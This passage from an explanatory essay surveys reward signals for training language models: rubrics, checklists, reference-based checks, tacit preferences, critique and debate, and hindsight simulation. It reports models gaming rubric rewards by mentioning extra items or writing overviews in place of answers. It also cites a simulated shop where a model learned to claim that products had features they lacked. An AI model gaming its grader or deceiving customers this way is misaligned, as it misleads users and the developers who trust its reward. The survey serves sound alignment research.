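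Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They tested it on another 1,000 prompts.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A model's overall score for the answer | 23.9% |
| A model's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
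| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctor-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the models trained on rubrics were tested with the same kind of grading used in their training. The best rubric method beat training on overall scores from a model by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

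Rubrics may also encourage a model to say too much. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria concern something an answer should include, and 22.5% concern something it should leave out. In the researchers' own rubrics, the shares were 90.2% and 8.6%. With criteria like these, a model can often raise its score by mentioning one more thing. HealthBench partly counters this by subtracting points for undesirable content.

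### Do rubrics beat preference rewards?

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) directly compares checklists with reward models trained on preference labels, which the medical experiment did not use for its rewards. The researchers took 130,000 requests from WildChat and had a language model write a checklist for each one, based on the ways that answers of varying quality could fail. The same model then scored answers on every item, with help from a program for exact requirements such as a particular keyword. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, using either the checklists or one of two preference reward models to decide which answer in each pair was better.

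The checklists improved the model on all five tests. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, its average score rose from 77.3 to 78.6, while both reward models lowered it to 76.0. But one of the reward models did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers to more ordinary requests. The paper's title therefore overstates the result. The checklists' advantage was clearest on tests that were themselves lists of requirements.

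In early experiments, some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers dealt with this by adding an item to every checklist on whether the answer addressed the request directly and suited its context. That is close to asking whether the answer is good, the vague question that checklists were supposed to replace.

### Checks taken from a reference answer

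Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, let programs do the grading during training. Beforehand, a language model picks out the key points in a reference answer and a few keywords for each. It also writes small programs that check features of style, such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score. For each key point, the content score is

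longest sequence of keywords in the same order / number of keywords in the longer list

Scoring an answer by the order of its keywords can reveal some errors. Suppose a reference says that a soft yolk takes six minutes and a hard one ten, and the keywords are "soft", "six minutes", "hard" and "ten minutes". An answer that swaps the times contains all four, but at most two in the right order, so it scores 50%. Other errors would be missed. "Antibiotics kill the viruses that cause colds" contains "antibiotics", "viruses" and "colds" in the same order as the true statement that they don't, so it gets full marks unless the keywords include the negation.

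Jiang and colleagues compared this method with a preference reward model and with rubrics like those Gunjal and colleagues used. The table gives average scores on five tests of open-ended requests.

| Training method | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Rubrics graded by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Checks from reference answers | 31.1 | 39.8 |
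| Imitating ten times as many reference answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |

Rubrics did no better than preferences here. The checks did better than both, but only slightly better than imitating a larger set of reference answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers and the checks, so the method mostly teaches a model to write what GPT-4o-mini would. It could improve accuracy more if experts reviewed the reference answers.

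Rubrics also depend on the model that applies them. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries in a test set were supported by the articles they summarised. The question was narrow and the models were given the article, but they agreed with human annotators only 70–74% of the time. A smaller model trained on similar human judgements had a correlation of 0.59 with the annotators, compared with at most 0.50 for the others. It may partly have learned the annotators' habits, so this doesn't prove that it was more accurate. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, so a second grader may repeat the first one's mistakes.

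### What people can't put into a rubric

A rubric can include only what someone has put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much this leaves out. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. These judgements were choices people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project adopted and which jokes readers upvoted.

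For each of 42 tasks, the researchers built three models to predict which texts people had favoured:

- The first used only programs. To assess a story's plot, for example, one program looks at its length, its paragraphs and how common words ending in "-ed" and "-ing" are in each third.
- The second added written criteria, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbling. A language model graded each text on each criterion.
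- The third, the full model, learned directly from the texts and people's choices, and could also use the scores from the programs and criteria.

They measured each model's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one. Guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the written criteria and programs reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of predictable preference that the criteria captured is therefore

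(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

This gap could exist because the criteria were poor, or because the full model learned something unrelated to quality, such as when people posted their stories. Spangher and colleagues therefore searched for criteria over several rounds, refined the wording and tried different graders. They also removed or adjusted for features they judged irrelevant, such as signatures and automated notices.

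To estimate what further searching would add, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If G is the accuracy gained from the search and μ is the share of the latest proposals that were new, the allowance for undiscovered criteria is

G × μ / (1 − μ)

For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.37, so the allowance was only about 0.009. The method is less reliable than this precise figure suggests. The researchers tested the allowance at 30 points, and it was large enough at all of them according to the main text, but an appendix lists only 18 clear successes.

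The size of the gap also depends on how the criteria are found. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria found by other methods, along with the allowance, the criteria's AUC for stories rose to 0.712, or 73% of the predictable preference. Across 13 tasks, the average share left unexplained fell from 38% to 21%. For the BBC's most-read articles, the unexplained share disappeared.

### Where written criteria fall short

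By the main estimates, written criteria and programs together captured at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. These figures are for whole fields. On individual tasks, the share not captured was up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Programs alone captured 13–80%, depending on the task.

On Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for mathematics, correctness checks barely predicted which answer the asker would accept. Their AUC was at most 0.55, compared with 0.65–0.66 for written criteria. Askers may still care about correctness, since the best written criteria included whether every step follows and whether the argument hides any assumptions. Both are matters of correctness that a simple program can't check in a proof written in ordinary language.

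Votes on the same site also show why popularity isn't the same as merit. In 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the earlier answer had the higher score 67% of the time, and the longer answer only 53% of the time. An early answer has more time to collect votes, however good it is. The researchers adjusted the data for this, but they accept that such labels can be poor stand-ins for preference. Citations, for example, measure attention, and a project may reject good code because it has other priorities.

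Written criteria explained experts' selections better than they explained popular votes. Within peer review, the criteria captured 64% of what could be predicted about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. They also tended to miss more when more people took part in a judgement. When two annotators studied texts that scored high with the full model but not with the criteria, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but struggled to describe them precisely enough for a grader.

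Spangher and colleagues then tested whether selecting texts by written criteria would lose what the criteria leave out. They generated 18 answers to each prompt, added human answers where these existed, and had the full model and the criteria model rank them all. The full model's top-ranked answer was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked answer was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Selecting by the written criteria therefore lost more of the unwritten part than selecting by the full model lost of the written part. But nobody judged the generated texts, and the researchers didn't train a model on either ranking. The full model was also given the criteria scores, so some imbalance is unsurprising.

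Choices that people really made provide better evidence. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. For accepted answers on Math Stack Exchange, it was right 1.4 times as often.

The gap could be *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people use but can't state, though Spangher and colleagues don't conclude that it is. They ruled out several other explanations but didn't show this one directly, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study. A developer who trains on people's choices may capture some of what makes a story good, along with whatever else made it popular.

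### Helping people judge

Experts can help most by supplying facts that the grader lacks. In the medical experiment, model-written rubrics did worse than doctors' rubrics when the model had no reference answer, but about as well when it had one. Checking one reference answer may therefore be a better use of a doctor's time than comparing dozens of drafts. Experts still disagree, though. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules didn't.

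Language models can also point out errors for people to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and others at OpenAI found that people who read a model's critiques of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and others, also at OpenAI, trained models to criticise code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

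A critique can be wrong, so another approach is to have two models argue for opposite answers. Khan and others tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about long stories. The debaters could quote the stories, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges who hadn't read the stories chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

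Judges seem to do better when an expert has an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and others, 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, but only 74% after questioning a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Reliable evidence matters too. In an earlier experiment by Parrish and others (2022), giving readers one written argument for each side didn't improve their accuracy, but showing them selected passages from the text did. All these experiments used questions with known answers. If nobody knows the answer, a developer can't easily tell whether a debate has helped or misled the judge.

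### Rating advice after the outcome

A better-informed judge may still not know how advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Its lead researchers also led the work on the simulated shop, where a model learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the new method, a language model simulates what happens after a conversation before anyone rates it. For example, the customer might buy the television and discover that it has no 8K screen. The rating then depends on the simulated outcome instead of on what the customer expected.

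The researchers tested training on hindsight ratings in the shop and in two similar settings, where models recommended restaurants and online courses. It served users better than training on immediate ratings, including in a study with human participants. The researchers' mathematical analysis suggests that the method can work even when the AI system simulates the outcomes itself, because the system can no longer raise its rating just by making the user hopeful.

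The method works best when the outcome is easy to simulate, like a missing feature. Nobody can reliably simulate whether a woman will be glad in five years that she left her job for a start-up. A simulator can also share the model's mistakes. If it simulates antibiotics curing colds, the simulated patient will recover and praise the bad advice. Waiting for real outcomes avoids this problem but takes longer, and real outcomes can mislead people too. Ann might credit the antibiotics for curing a cold that would have cleared up anyway.

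### Which signal suits which task

A developer can choose the training signal based on what makes an answer good. The first four rows of the table below follow the earlier division of tasks, and the last row adds a category for help whose value appears later.

| Task | Most suitable signal | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A sum or a program | A verifier | Faulty tests, and right answers that are hard to follow |
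| A medical claim | A rubric based on a reference answer that an expert has checked, or annotators with sources and critiques | Outdated references, and graders who miss unsupported claims |
| Personal advice | A rubric for facts and overlooked considerations, plus the user's rating after the outcome | Luck in how things turn out, and disputed weights |
| A poem or a joke | Choices by the people it is for | Popularity, and differences between one reader and the average |
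| Teaching | A later test without the model's help | Slow feedback, and skills that the test doesn't measure |

When a request needs more than one of these signals, a developer can add up their scores if the qualities they measure can reasonably make up for each other, such as warmth and brevity in a letter. This works badly when one error can make the whole answer harmful. In the bicarbonate example, the developer could instead give no reward to any answer that recommends the full dose at once, however clearly it sets out the calculation.
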